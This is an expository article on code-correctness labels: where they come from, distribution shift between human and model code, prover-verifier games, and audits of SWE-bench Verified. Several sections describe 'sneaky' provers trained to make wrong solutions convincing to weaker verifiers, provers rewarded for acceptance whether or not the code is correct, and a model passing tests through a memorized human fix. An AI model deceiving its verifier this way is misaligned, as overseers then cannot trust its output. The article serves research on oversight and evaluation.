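# Labelled datasets of correct and incorrect code: who supplies the labels, and whether human-written code matches what a model writes

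## What makes code correct, and where the labels come from

In a labelled dataset of code, each program comes with a statement of what it should do and a label, "correct" or "incorrect", for whether it does it. AI developers use these datasets to train and test systems that check code, and they use the same kind of label to train models that write code. How far anyone can rely on a dataset depends on who decided what each program should do and whether it does it. It also depends on whose programs the dataset contains, because a checker trained on human programmers' mistakes, or on errors planted deliberately, may meet different errors in code written by a model.

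### Correct with respect to what

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a very small task: given a list of integers, remove duplicates. Here are two Python programs for it.

```
def a(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def b(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], program a returns [1, 2, 3, 4] and program b returns [1, 3, 4]. Program a keeps one copy of every number, and program b removes every number that occurs more than once. Which program is correct depends on which of these the person who set the task wanted. The two programs agree on any list with no repeats, so both pass a test that uses only such lists.

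Code can only be judged correct or incorrect against a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do, written in ordinary language, as tests or in a formal language. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) treats a formal specification as a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs for each of those inputs. A program is correct for that specification if every permitted input leads to an acceptable output. A square-root program that crashes on −4 can therefore still be correct if its precondition excludes negative numbers.

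This scheme doesn't guarantee that the specification is the one the user wanted. *Theory of Programs* (2015) points out that a specification could only be checked against another, higher-level specification, which would itself need checking. Lahiri gives the user the final authority, and then writes the second reading of the duplicates task as a formal postcondition: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. The output [4, 3, 1, 1] satisfies this postcondition even though it repeats 1.

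A label marks a program as correct or incorrect for a given specification. A verifier, which can be a test suite, a proof checker or a trained model, judges whether code meets its specification. A false positive is incorrect code marked correct, and a false negative is correct code marked incorrect. (Papers on bug detection often reverse these terms because they count a bug as a positive.) Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra machine-generated tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct programs that passed also fell, from 100% to 80.52%.

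### Who supplies the label

The most readily available labels come from the programmer's own tests. These cover the inputs the programmer thought of, and a programmer who misread the task will make the same mistake in the tests as in the code. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked at programs that passed the human-written tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short tasks, but failed more thorough tests. In one example, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The program converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

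Online judges, the websites that run programming contests, supply verdicts in bulk by running each submission against tests hidden from its author. According to *CodeContests+* (2025), the older dataset CodeContests has tens of millions of submissions with such verdicts. The verdicts are only as reliable as the tests, and the same is true when researchers build a copy of the judge to check new programs. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of test cases rose, which means that the smaller test sets had let wrong programs through. Faulty tests can also reject correct programs. *CodeContests+* found many invalid test cases in CodeContests, some of which stop programs from running properly. Some contest problems also have several right answers for one input. For these, the judge needs a special checking program, because comparing a program's output with a single stored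 answer can fail a correct one, as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) explains.

A third source is the history of real software projects. When a developer fixes a reported bug, the project keeps the old code, the fix (called the gold patch if a benchmark adopts it as its reference solution) and usually some new tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to separate the fix from the tests, restore the project to its state before the fix, and run the tests on the fix a model proposes. Because the developer wrote those tests for one particular fix, they may require details the task never mentions, such as the exact wording of a message. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) calls such a test a fair regression test but a wrong label. Project records are also inconsistent about what counted as a bug.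 A survey by She, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence*, reports mislabelling rates of 2% to 29% in datasets of bug reports and software defects. In three well-known datasets of security vulnerabilities, the rate reached nearly 30% at worst, and the more common mistake was marking harmless code as vulnerable.

Paid reviewers can read the request along with the code, so they can notice a mismatch that no test covers, but their judgments can be unreliable. Lahiri reports a small study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time unaided and 84% of the time with a tool called TiCoder. The tool finds inputs for which candidate programs produce different outputs and has the developer choose the correct one. Much of the gain probably comes from making people settle the specification before they judge the code. Reviewers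 of formal specifications also make mistakes. In one case, experts gave a "strong" rating to a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays, although a program that always returns nothing would satisfy it.

A proof checker accepts a program only with a proof that covers every permitted input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that a checker may reject correct programs. It can also accept a wrong program if the formal specification leaves out a requirement.

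The remaining option is to have another model judge the code. Model judges are quick, but different judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote among those judges would label these answers correct. On software tasks, the same study found a model judge too strict to be useful when the policy had one attempt per problem. Filtering by the judge's verdicts threw away correct fixes, which cut the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%.

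Measuring how often any of these sources is wrong requires a second source, which can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited every program that had earned a reward but was then counted as a false positive. Human-adjudicated rules confirmed that 47.57% of these programs were wrong. For the rest, the problem may well have been in the tests.

### What the labels are for

Developers use correctness labels to train verifiers, to reward a policy (the model that writes the code) during training, and to measure how good a verifier or policy is. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes many programs, and each gets a reward, often 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. An update then makes the policy more likely to write programs like the rewarded ones.

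Label errors cause different problems in reinforcement learning and in measurement. In reinforcement learning, a false positive reinforces wrong code and a false negative penalises correct code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* separates two kinds of over-strict test suite. If the tests reject every reasonable program, all rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the task. If they reject only some reasonable programs, the policy learns to match details that nobody asked for. These errors don't average out over a long run because, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* stresses, a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears. In measurement, the danger is that errors go unnoticed. Stroebl and colleagues could see the false positives of the HumanEval tests only because they graded the programs with a second, larger suite.

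### When the policy's code differs from the dataset's

Even if every label in a dataset is correct, a verifier trained on it may still fail on a policy's code. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) explicitly states the usual assumption that the verifier's labelled examples, each a pair of specification and program, come from the same probability distribution as the pairs it will have to judge. Let D be the distribution behind the dataset and Q the distribution of the policy's programs. Distribution shift is any difference between the examples a verifier was trained on and those it is used on, here between D and Q. On-policy data, meaning examples sampled from the current version of the policy, avoid this shift, at least until the policy's next update.

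There is a simple limit on the harm. Let E be the set of pairs that the verifier misjudges. Its error rate on the dataset is D(E), the probability that a pair from D lands in E, and its error rate on the policy's code is Q(E). The total variation distance between D and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set B of pairs:

TV(D, Q) = max over B of |D(B) − Q(B)|

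E is one such set, so

|Q(E) − D(E)| ≤ TV(D, Q).

If a verifier errs on 5% of the dataset, and the distance between the dataset and the policy's code is 0.1, it errs on at most 15% of the policy's code. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the classic form of this result, which has a factor of 2 in the definition of the distance and an extra term for any difference between the labelling rules for the two sets of code. That term should be zero for code, because the specification and the program determine the true label, regardless of who wrote the program. It is no longer zero when, for instance, reviewers labelled the human programs and a test suite labelled the model's.

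The bound holds for code but is seldom very useful. The survey notes that the distance in the bound cannot be estimated from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two programmers also rarely write the same forty-line program character for character, so the distance between whole programs may be close to 1, where the bound allows any error. Later theory replaced this distance with one that counts only the differences a given family of classifiers could detect. Training a classifier to tell the two sources apart gives an estimate of the new distance. If the classifier cannot tell human code from the policy's, the shift should matter little to verifiers of comparable power.

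A verifier can become much less useful when fewer programs are buggy, even if its error rate stays the same. A verifier that catches 90% of buggy programs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones has a 10% error rate however many programs are buggy. If 500 of 1,000 programs are buggy, it flags 450 buggy programs and 50 good ones, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 50 are buggy, it flags 45 buggy programs and 95 good ones, so about 32% of its flags are right.

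She and colleagues cite a real case from vulnerability detection. Models with F1 scores above 90% on balanced data fell to 18.47% on a realistic set in which 6% of the examples were vulnerable. F1 combines the share of bugs caught with the share of flags that are right. They still caught 91.24% of the vulnerable code, which implies that about one flag in ten was right. The rarity of bugs explains only part of the drop, since a model that kept its balanced-data error rates would have scored about 50%, on a rough calculation. The rest of the drop suggests that the realistic code was also different in kind.

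### Reweighting, and where it stops

The standard remedy for a shift is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example x in the dataset by Q(x)/D(x), the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under D. The average weighted loss over D then equals the average loss over Q. When only the proportions of the labels change, the ratio depends only on the label, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) sets out. In the example above, each buggy program gets the weight 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each good one 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and the half-buggy dataset then gives the right answer of 32%.

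Importance weighting works only where the dataset contains the relevant code. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved that the weighted loss equals the true loss if the training data cover everything that can occur in use, and is too low for every classifier if they do not. For example, 30% of a policy's programs might call a library function that does not exist, a mistake that never appears in a dataset of human code. If the verifier misjudges all of these programs and 10% of the rest, its true error rate is 37%, but the weighted estimate is 7% because the dataset has no examples of the mistake to weight. Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add labelled examples from the uncovered region to the training set, which here means labelling some of the policy's own code.

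Partial coverage also causes problems. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that one or a few examples with very large weights can dominate the result.

A policy in training adds a further difficulty, because Q changes with every update while the dataset stays fixed. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed this for reward models, which are trained verifiers that give scores. A reward model trained on the starting policy's answers is in general no longer the best available one after the first update, even with unlimited data from that policy. The score keeps rising while the quality people see stalls or falls. Ackermann and colleagues reweighted the old examples by the ratio of their probabilities under the current and the starting policy, which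 improved the final policies. Their tasks were summaries and chatbot replies, and both probabilities were available because a language model had written all the answers. The probability that a human programmer would have written a given file is unknown, so the ratio would have to be estimated, which *Mandoline* (2021) describes as hard for complex, high-dimensional data.

### The same tests, different authors

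So far we have assumed that the labels are perfect. In practice most labels come from tests, and how reliable a test result is depends on whose code is being tested. Suppose a test suite rejects 20% of correct programs and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If a policy gets half of 1,000 programs right, 400 correct programs and 50 wrong ones pass, so 89% of the passing programs are correct. If it gets a tenth right, 80 correct programs and 90 wrong ones pass, so 47% of the passing programs are correct.

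| Policy's programs that are correct | Correct among those that pass | Wrong among those that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% | 98% |

As the policy improves, "correct" labels become more reliable and "incorrect" labels less reliable. With a strong policy, two out of three rejected programs in this example are correct, so a verifier trained on the rejected programs as examples of bugs will learn mostly from correct code labelled incorrect.

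Iyengar gives the general formula for the share of accepted programs that are correct. If a policy writes a correct program with probability p, and the tests accept correct programs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, that share is tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). Sampling more programs and submitting one that passes cannot raise success on the task above that share.

The example holds t and f fixed, but they are not fixed in practice. In a study of 17 models, Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. A strong model's remaining mistakes are evidently more often the kind that simple tests miss. This is consistent with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues that programs which pass are more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Their result concerns the share of passing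 programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept all correct programs. With Iyengar's acceptance rates, the formula then implies that about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

Iyengar advises measuring a verifier again whenever the author of the code changes. Adjusting the pass threshold can partly correct a verifier that gives a score, but a pass-or-fail test suite has no such threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems more often when they came from the stronger of two models. The pattern disappeared when he reset the threshold for each author so that 90% of that author's correct answers passed.

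## Human solutions with inserted bugs: the neural interactive proofs dataset

A user may want code from a powerful model but trust only a weaker one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, December 2024, revised 2025) studies whether the weaker model, called the verifier, can judge the code better by questioning the stronger one, called the prover. The prover earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts the code, correct or not.

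The paper compares several such set-ups, which researchers call prover-verifier games. In nip, the verifier questions one prover and then accepts or rejects the code. In mnip, it questions two provers that both argue for acceptance and cannot confer during the questioning. In debate, one prover argues for acceptance and the other for rejection.

The theory assumes that the verifier's labelled cases, each a pair of specification and program, are drawn independently from the distribution on which it will be judged. In the paper's motivating example, the prover wrote the programs, so the verifier would be learning from on-policy data. In the experiment, people wrote the programs and another model added the bugs.

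### Making the dataset

The problems come from APPS, a dataset described by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. It contains 10,000 programming problems from sites such as Codeforces, Kattis, AtCoder and Codewars, along with 131,777 tests and 232,421 human solutions. The specifications are in ordinary language and average 293 words.

For each problem, Hammond and Adam-Day took two human solutions and left one unchanged. They gave the other to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to insert an error that would be hard to spot and would make the program fail on a small fraction of inputs. The model had to keep the formatting and variable names. They kept the result if it was valid Python and failed at least one APPS test, and otherwise tried another human solution. They then removed all comments. This gave them 4,877 problems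 with two programs each, a tenth of which they held back for testing. GPT-4o served as the provers, and GPT-4o-mini, which had inserted the bugs, also served as the verifier.

The median edit distance was seven, so half of the bugs took seven or fewer single-character insertions, deletions or replacements. An incorrect program is therefore a human solution with a few characters changed. This similarity between correct and incorrect programs is useful because the verifier can't succeed by recognising who wrote them. However, the balance between them is artificial. The verifier's prompt gives a 50% chance of a subtle bug, which would be five times too high for a policy that gets 90% of its programs right.

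### A bug one character long

The paper's appendix shows one of the inserted bugs. Before the change, the part that matters worked like this (the variable names here are clearer than the program's own):

```
for spot in range(n):
    for next_spot in tracks_from[spot]:
        new_level = level[spot] + 1
        if new_level == 4:
            new_level = 1
        level[next_spot] = max(level[next_spot], new_level)
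```

GPT-4o-mini changed the 4 to a 5. The appendix shows the program without the problem statement, but the code fits a Codeforces problem called "Ski Accidents". A resort has numbered spots joined by one-way downhill tracks. The program must close at most four sevenths of the spots so that no skier can take two tracks in a row.

The program does this by giving each spot a level and closing every spot at level 3. All spots start at level 1. A track from a level-1 spot raises the next spot to level 2, and a track from a level-2 spot raises the next to level 3. The count restarts at 1 after a level-3 spot, because closing that spot breaks the path.

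On a single chain of six spots, the original program assigns levels 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and closes the third and sixth spots. With the 5 in place, the count restarts one step too late, so the levels are 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 and only the third spot closes. A skier can still go from the fourth spot to the fifth and then the sixth. The two programs print the same answer on a chain of five spots or fewer, so a test with a chain that short would miss the bug.

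### What the labels inherit from APPS

The untouched programs are labelled "correct" because APPS lists them as solutions. The procedure Hammond and Adam-Day describe tests the modified program but not the original. Collections of contest solutions do contain errors. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that for 6.62% of 32,500 contest problems, some of them from Codeforces and AtCoder, every supposedly correct reference program was wrong. Official tests can also miss errors. For *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), AI agents looked for these missed errors using methods such as trying every very small input. An author checked 203 of the findings by hand and upheld all of them.

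The "incorrect" label requires a failed test, so it's wrong if the test rejected a correct program. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that APPS tests never do this, since the tests come from websites with many users. But their evaluation compares a program's output with one stored answer. The problem "Ski Accidents" accepts any valid set of closures, so a correct program would fail this comparison if it output a different set from the stored one.

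Nobody seems to have measured how common this is in APPS, but there is a figure for the similar dataset CodeContests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the dataset's "correct" Python solutions on its tests, and some of them failed for 35 of 122 problems, partly because the tests accepted only one answer where several were right. If a human solution in APPS already fails a test for this reason, almost any edit to it will pass Hammond and Adam-Day's filter, even a harmless one. Running the original on the same tests would catch these cases, but not an edit that changes the output from one valid answer to another.

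### Which bugs get through the filter

The better-documented weakness of APPS is the opposite, that its tests let wrong programs pass. Hendrycks and colleagues manually examined problems with only two tests. GPT-Neo, an early open model, had passed 12 of them, but 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. The researchers put the false-positive rate below 1% because they divided the 8 by the 886 two-test problems that the model had not really solved. That rate is correct as the share of wrong programs that passed (about 0.9%), but 67% of the passing programs were wrong. Their denominators also imply that a third of the 5,000 problems in the test half of APPS had only two or three tests.

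*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) found something similar on a wider range of APPS problems. Of 50 passing programs, each for a different problem, 60% were wrong and another 10% were correct but too slow. The model had up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, which gives wrong programs many chances to pass by luck. Results collected in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) suggest that the problem doesn't depend on so many attempts. One method using GPT-3.5 scored 35.7 on APPS and 10.3 on APPS-ET, a version with extra tests. If the two scores cover the same problems, about 71% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set, though some of the extra tests may be faulty.

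Lenient tests are less of a problem for a dataset of inserted bugs than these numbers suggest. The filter discards any buggy program that passes every test, so the program never gets a wrong label. Lenient tests do affect which bugs remain. If a bug makes the program fail on a fraction q of inputs, and a problem has k tests, each an independent random input, the filter keeps the bug with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

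| Inputs on which the bug shows | Kept with 2 tests | Kept with 5 tests | Kept with 21 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 66% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | almost 100% |

Real tests are chosen rather than random, and good ones target awkward cases, but the effect should go in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to write bugs that show on few inputs, and the filter discards these bugs most often. Problems in the test half of APPS average 21.2 tests. The published totals imply only about five per problem in the training half, so the selection would be much stronger if the 4,877 problems came mainly from there.

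More tests for the APPS problems would allow the dataset to include subtler bugs. The AlphaCode team made extra tests for CodeContests by altering existing inputs, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. Together with dropping problems that had too few tests, this cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. The same method could be used on APPS, but it wouldn't work for problems with several right answers, because correct solutions to those give different outputs.

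### Whose mistakes the verifier learns

Even with perfect labels, the experiment would differ from the motivating example, because the prover chooses only its argument and not the code it defends. In the motivating example, an untrustworthy prover could also write the code, and might give it a flaw that is easy to explain away.

The mistakes are also likely to differ. Someone who misreads a problem or picks an unsuitable algorithm writes a program that is wrong throughout, and changing seven characters of a working solution will rarely produce such a program. The filter adds to the difference because it leaves Hammond and Adam-Day's dataset with only mistakes that the tests catch, which a policy trained on hidden tests will tend to have stopped making.

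Naturally occurring bugs were available in large numbers. The training part of CodeContests has an average of 281 Python submissions per problem, of which 53% are incorrect. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* uses 118,611 incorrect human submissions to 500 Codeforces problems, all of which run, pass the basic tests and fail only under less obvious conditions. Using submissions like these would replace artificial mistakes with real ones, but they would still come from people rather than the prover. So do bugs inserted by hand, such as those paid programmers wrote for OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT. Getting the prover's own mistakes in their natural proportions requires sampling from the prover.

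### What the experiment found

Hammond and Adam-Day trained the provers and the verifier over eight rounds, fine-tuning each model on the conversations in which it had earned a reward. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone. The best two, nip and mnip, added about 11 percentage points of accuracy.

Some of that gain reflects a badly trained baseline. The lone verifier began by rejecting too many programs, and training made this worse because each new round used only conversations with a correct verdict. When a verifier usually rejects, most of its correct verdicts are rejections. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in 80% of the data, reducing that share to zero over time. The lone verifier became much more accurate, while the accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little, so the advantage of interaction must have shrunk. The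 change also makes the verifier depend more directly on the labels.

They also ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier, and mnip did best. Label errors matter more here than for average accuracy, because a mislabelled program that the verifier judges correctly all ten times counts as one of its worst failures.

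None of this undermines the paper's main purpose, which is to compare protocols, because all of them were tested on the same programs and label errors alone could hardly produce an 11-point gain. Hammond and Adam-Day do not claim to predict how a verifier would do on a deployed model's code, and they call their two test domains far from representative. The ranking of the protocols could still depend on the kind of bug. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that debate did poorly because it is easier to argue that one line is wrong than that a whole program is right. When a bug has been inserted, the prover arguing for rejection has exactly one small flaw to point to, but a program with the wrong algorithm might lead to a different kind of argument.

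### An adversary that can propose any program

The theory's goal is a verifier that is reliable even in the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that training on a finite dataset can be enough if both the worst error in the dataset is close to the worst error anywhere and minimising the average error comes close to minimising the worst error.

To show that the first condition can hold, they divide the space of cases into K small regions, within each of which the verifier's error barely changes. If each region has probability at least p, the chance that m independent examples miss some region is at most K(1 − p)^m. To reach every region with probability at least 1 − δ, it is therefore enough to have

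m ≥ ln(K/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)).

With 1,000 regions, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 9,900 examples, close to the size of their dataset. If the rarest region has a probability of one in a million, the number rises to about 9.9 million. When the examples are human code, programs of a kind that a model often writes but people almost never do form such a rare region.

The idea of small regions also fits code poorly. The two ski programs differ by one character, and a verifier that accepts everything is right about only one of them. If distance means the number of edited characters, every program needs its own region. Hammond and Adam-Day offer the result only as an illustration and say that its conditions do not always hold.

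Their other remedy is to add an adversary to the game. For any verifier and prover, the adversary picks one correct case s and one incorrect case x, and its loss is

−ℓ(s) − ℓ(x),

where ℓ is the verifier's error on a case. The adversary does best by finding the cases that the verifier gets most wrong. They prove that the verifier and prover strategies that are stable in this larger game are the same as in the worst-case game, so a search for hard cases can take the place of a representative dataset.

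This is demanding for the adversary, which must be able to produce any specification and program. Its outputs also need true labels, because one of its two cases must be correct and the other incorrect. If APPS tests supplied the labels, the adversary could earn its reward by finding a correct program that the tests reject. A verifier that rightly accepted the program would be marked wrong, and training would push it towards repeating the tests' errors. The experiment did not use an adversary.

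### Provers that write what they defend

Other prover-verifier games address the mismatch more directly by having the provers write the solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for grade-school mathematics. One model played both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for incorrect and convincing ones. In each round, a new verifier was trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the initial model and the provers of earlier rounds, so its training data reflected the provers' behaviour up to the previous round.

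The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's training compute, new sneaky provers could still find convincing wrong solutions until the fourth round. When it had a hundredth, after the initial round no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones contained a single subtle mistake. Hammond and Adam-Day asked GPT-4o-mini for this kind of subtle error, whereas these provers learned to produce it by competing with the verifier.

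Style becomes a problem again when provers write the solutions. Under one version of the reward, the verifiers did not become steadily more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Making small edits to human code avoids this shortcut, but the mistakes are then not the prover's own.

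Provers trained to convince a small verifier also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this by splitting the prover in two. A solver is trained only for correct answers and then kept fixed, and a translator rewrites its solutions in a form the verifier can check. A "faithful" translator must keep the solver's answer, while a "sneaky" one is given the correct answer and must argue for a wrong one. The verifier trains on both kinds of translation, with each round's output weighted twice as heavily as the previous round's.

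On a set of school mathematics problems, the decoupled system got 56.9% right, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game got 22.3%, though they note that it may have scored lower because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Both studies could label every solution by comparing its final answer with a known one. This is easy and almost always right, although it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Programs have no single final answer to compare, so if provers wrote code, the labels would have to come from tests like those in APPS. The sneaky prover's reward would then lead it toward any correct program that the tests reject. A faithful translator would have to preserve what a program does on every input, and checking that two programs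 always agree is as hard as checking one program against its specification.

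## Project tests screened by experts: SWE-bench Verified

Contest problems like those in APPS come with a full statement of the task, but bug reports in real software projects are often vaguer, and developers write the accompanying tests for their own purposes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such reports into a benchmark for models that write code. OpenAI later paid developers to screen out unfair tasks and published 500 of the remaining ones as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

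### How a bug report becomes a label

On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, users report bugs and request features by opening "issues". To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

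The issue text, 195 words on average, is the specification, and the human fix is the gold patch. A model receives the issue and the old code but not the tests. Its patch counts as correct if it passes the project's fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, and the pass-to-pass tests, which check that nothing else has broken. In about 60% of tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the patch has solved the issue.

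Jimenez and colleagues wanted to allow solutions that differ from the human one, but the developers had written the tests to check their own fix. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user opened an issue saying that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asking whether they were missing something. After discussion in the pull request, the developers decided to retire the argument. Their test requires a warning in the exact words they chose, which nobody could work out from the issue.

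### The 2024 screening

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the issue was too vague to be fair and one for whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one of them was enough to remove the task. The developers could also report other serious problems.

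By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an issue that was too vague, and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the rest at random. The best score of its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks doesn't fully explain the increase.

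The any-one-of-three rule probably removed many sound tasks, as OpenAI acknowledges, but it missed any fault that no annotator noticed. To notice an unfair test, an annotator has to imagine a valid solution that the test would reject, often in an unfamiliar project. The two questions also covered only false negatives, so an annotator who thought the tests were too easy to pass had to say so in the free-form comments.

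Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was once confident that only 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were flawed. One reason was that maintainers had merged the fixes. Merging is good evidence for the gold patch, but it is little evidence of whether the tests would accept a different patch.

### What the engineers found in 2026

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not mention, and in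 18.8%, they checked functionality that the issue did not describe. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that give a variable's type. For an argument written `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name:

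```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

A solution that names this function differently, or that needs no new function, fails with an import error before any of the diagram tests run.

The audit's example of a wide test comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function missed the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are both divisible by 17. The pull request also resolved two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

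The 59.4% figure applies only to these 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They gave each task's issue and tests to two models from different companies and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks (23%). On a separate set of tasks with known answers, the pair flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Among the 500, the pair flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining failures will therefore be on tasks with faulty tests.

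Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of them passed. In one task, a user wanted pylint to follow a standard that puts data under `~/.local/share/`, instead of keeping its data in its own folder in the home directory. The original test requires the data to go in pylint's cache directory. None of the 30 systems had solved this task, and all 30 of their patches passed the loosened test.

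The 61% is an upper limit on how many of these patches were correct, because some wrong patches also pass looser tests. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those that passed came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one.

### How remembering the gold patch hides the fault

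SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects that model developers often train on, so a model may have already seen the human fix. Having seen the fix makes a task with a fair test easier, and it may be the only realistic way to pass a narrow test.

OpenAI noticed this when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An engineer who wrote an equally good fix without knowing about that later change would have failed the tests.

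Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks have a test that requires a name the task description doesn't state. Model A writes a correct fix for 80% of both these tasks and the other 80, but never produces the required names. Model B writes a correct fix for only 70% of each group, but has memorized the names from training. A passes 64 tasks and B passes 70, so the model that writes fewer correct fixes gets the higher score. The label "correct" then partly measures resemblance to one developer's code, and a policy trained with such labels would be rewarded for that resemblance.

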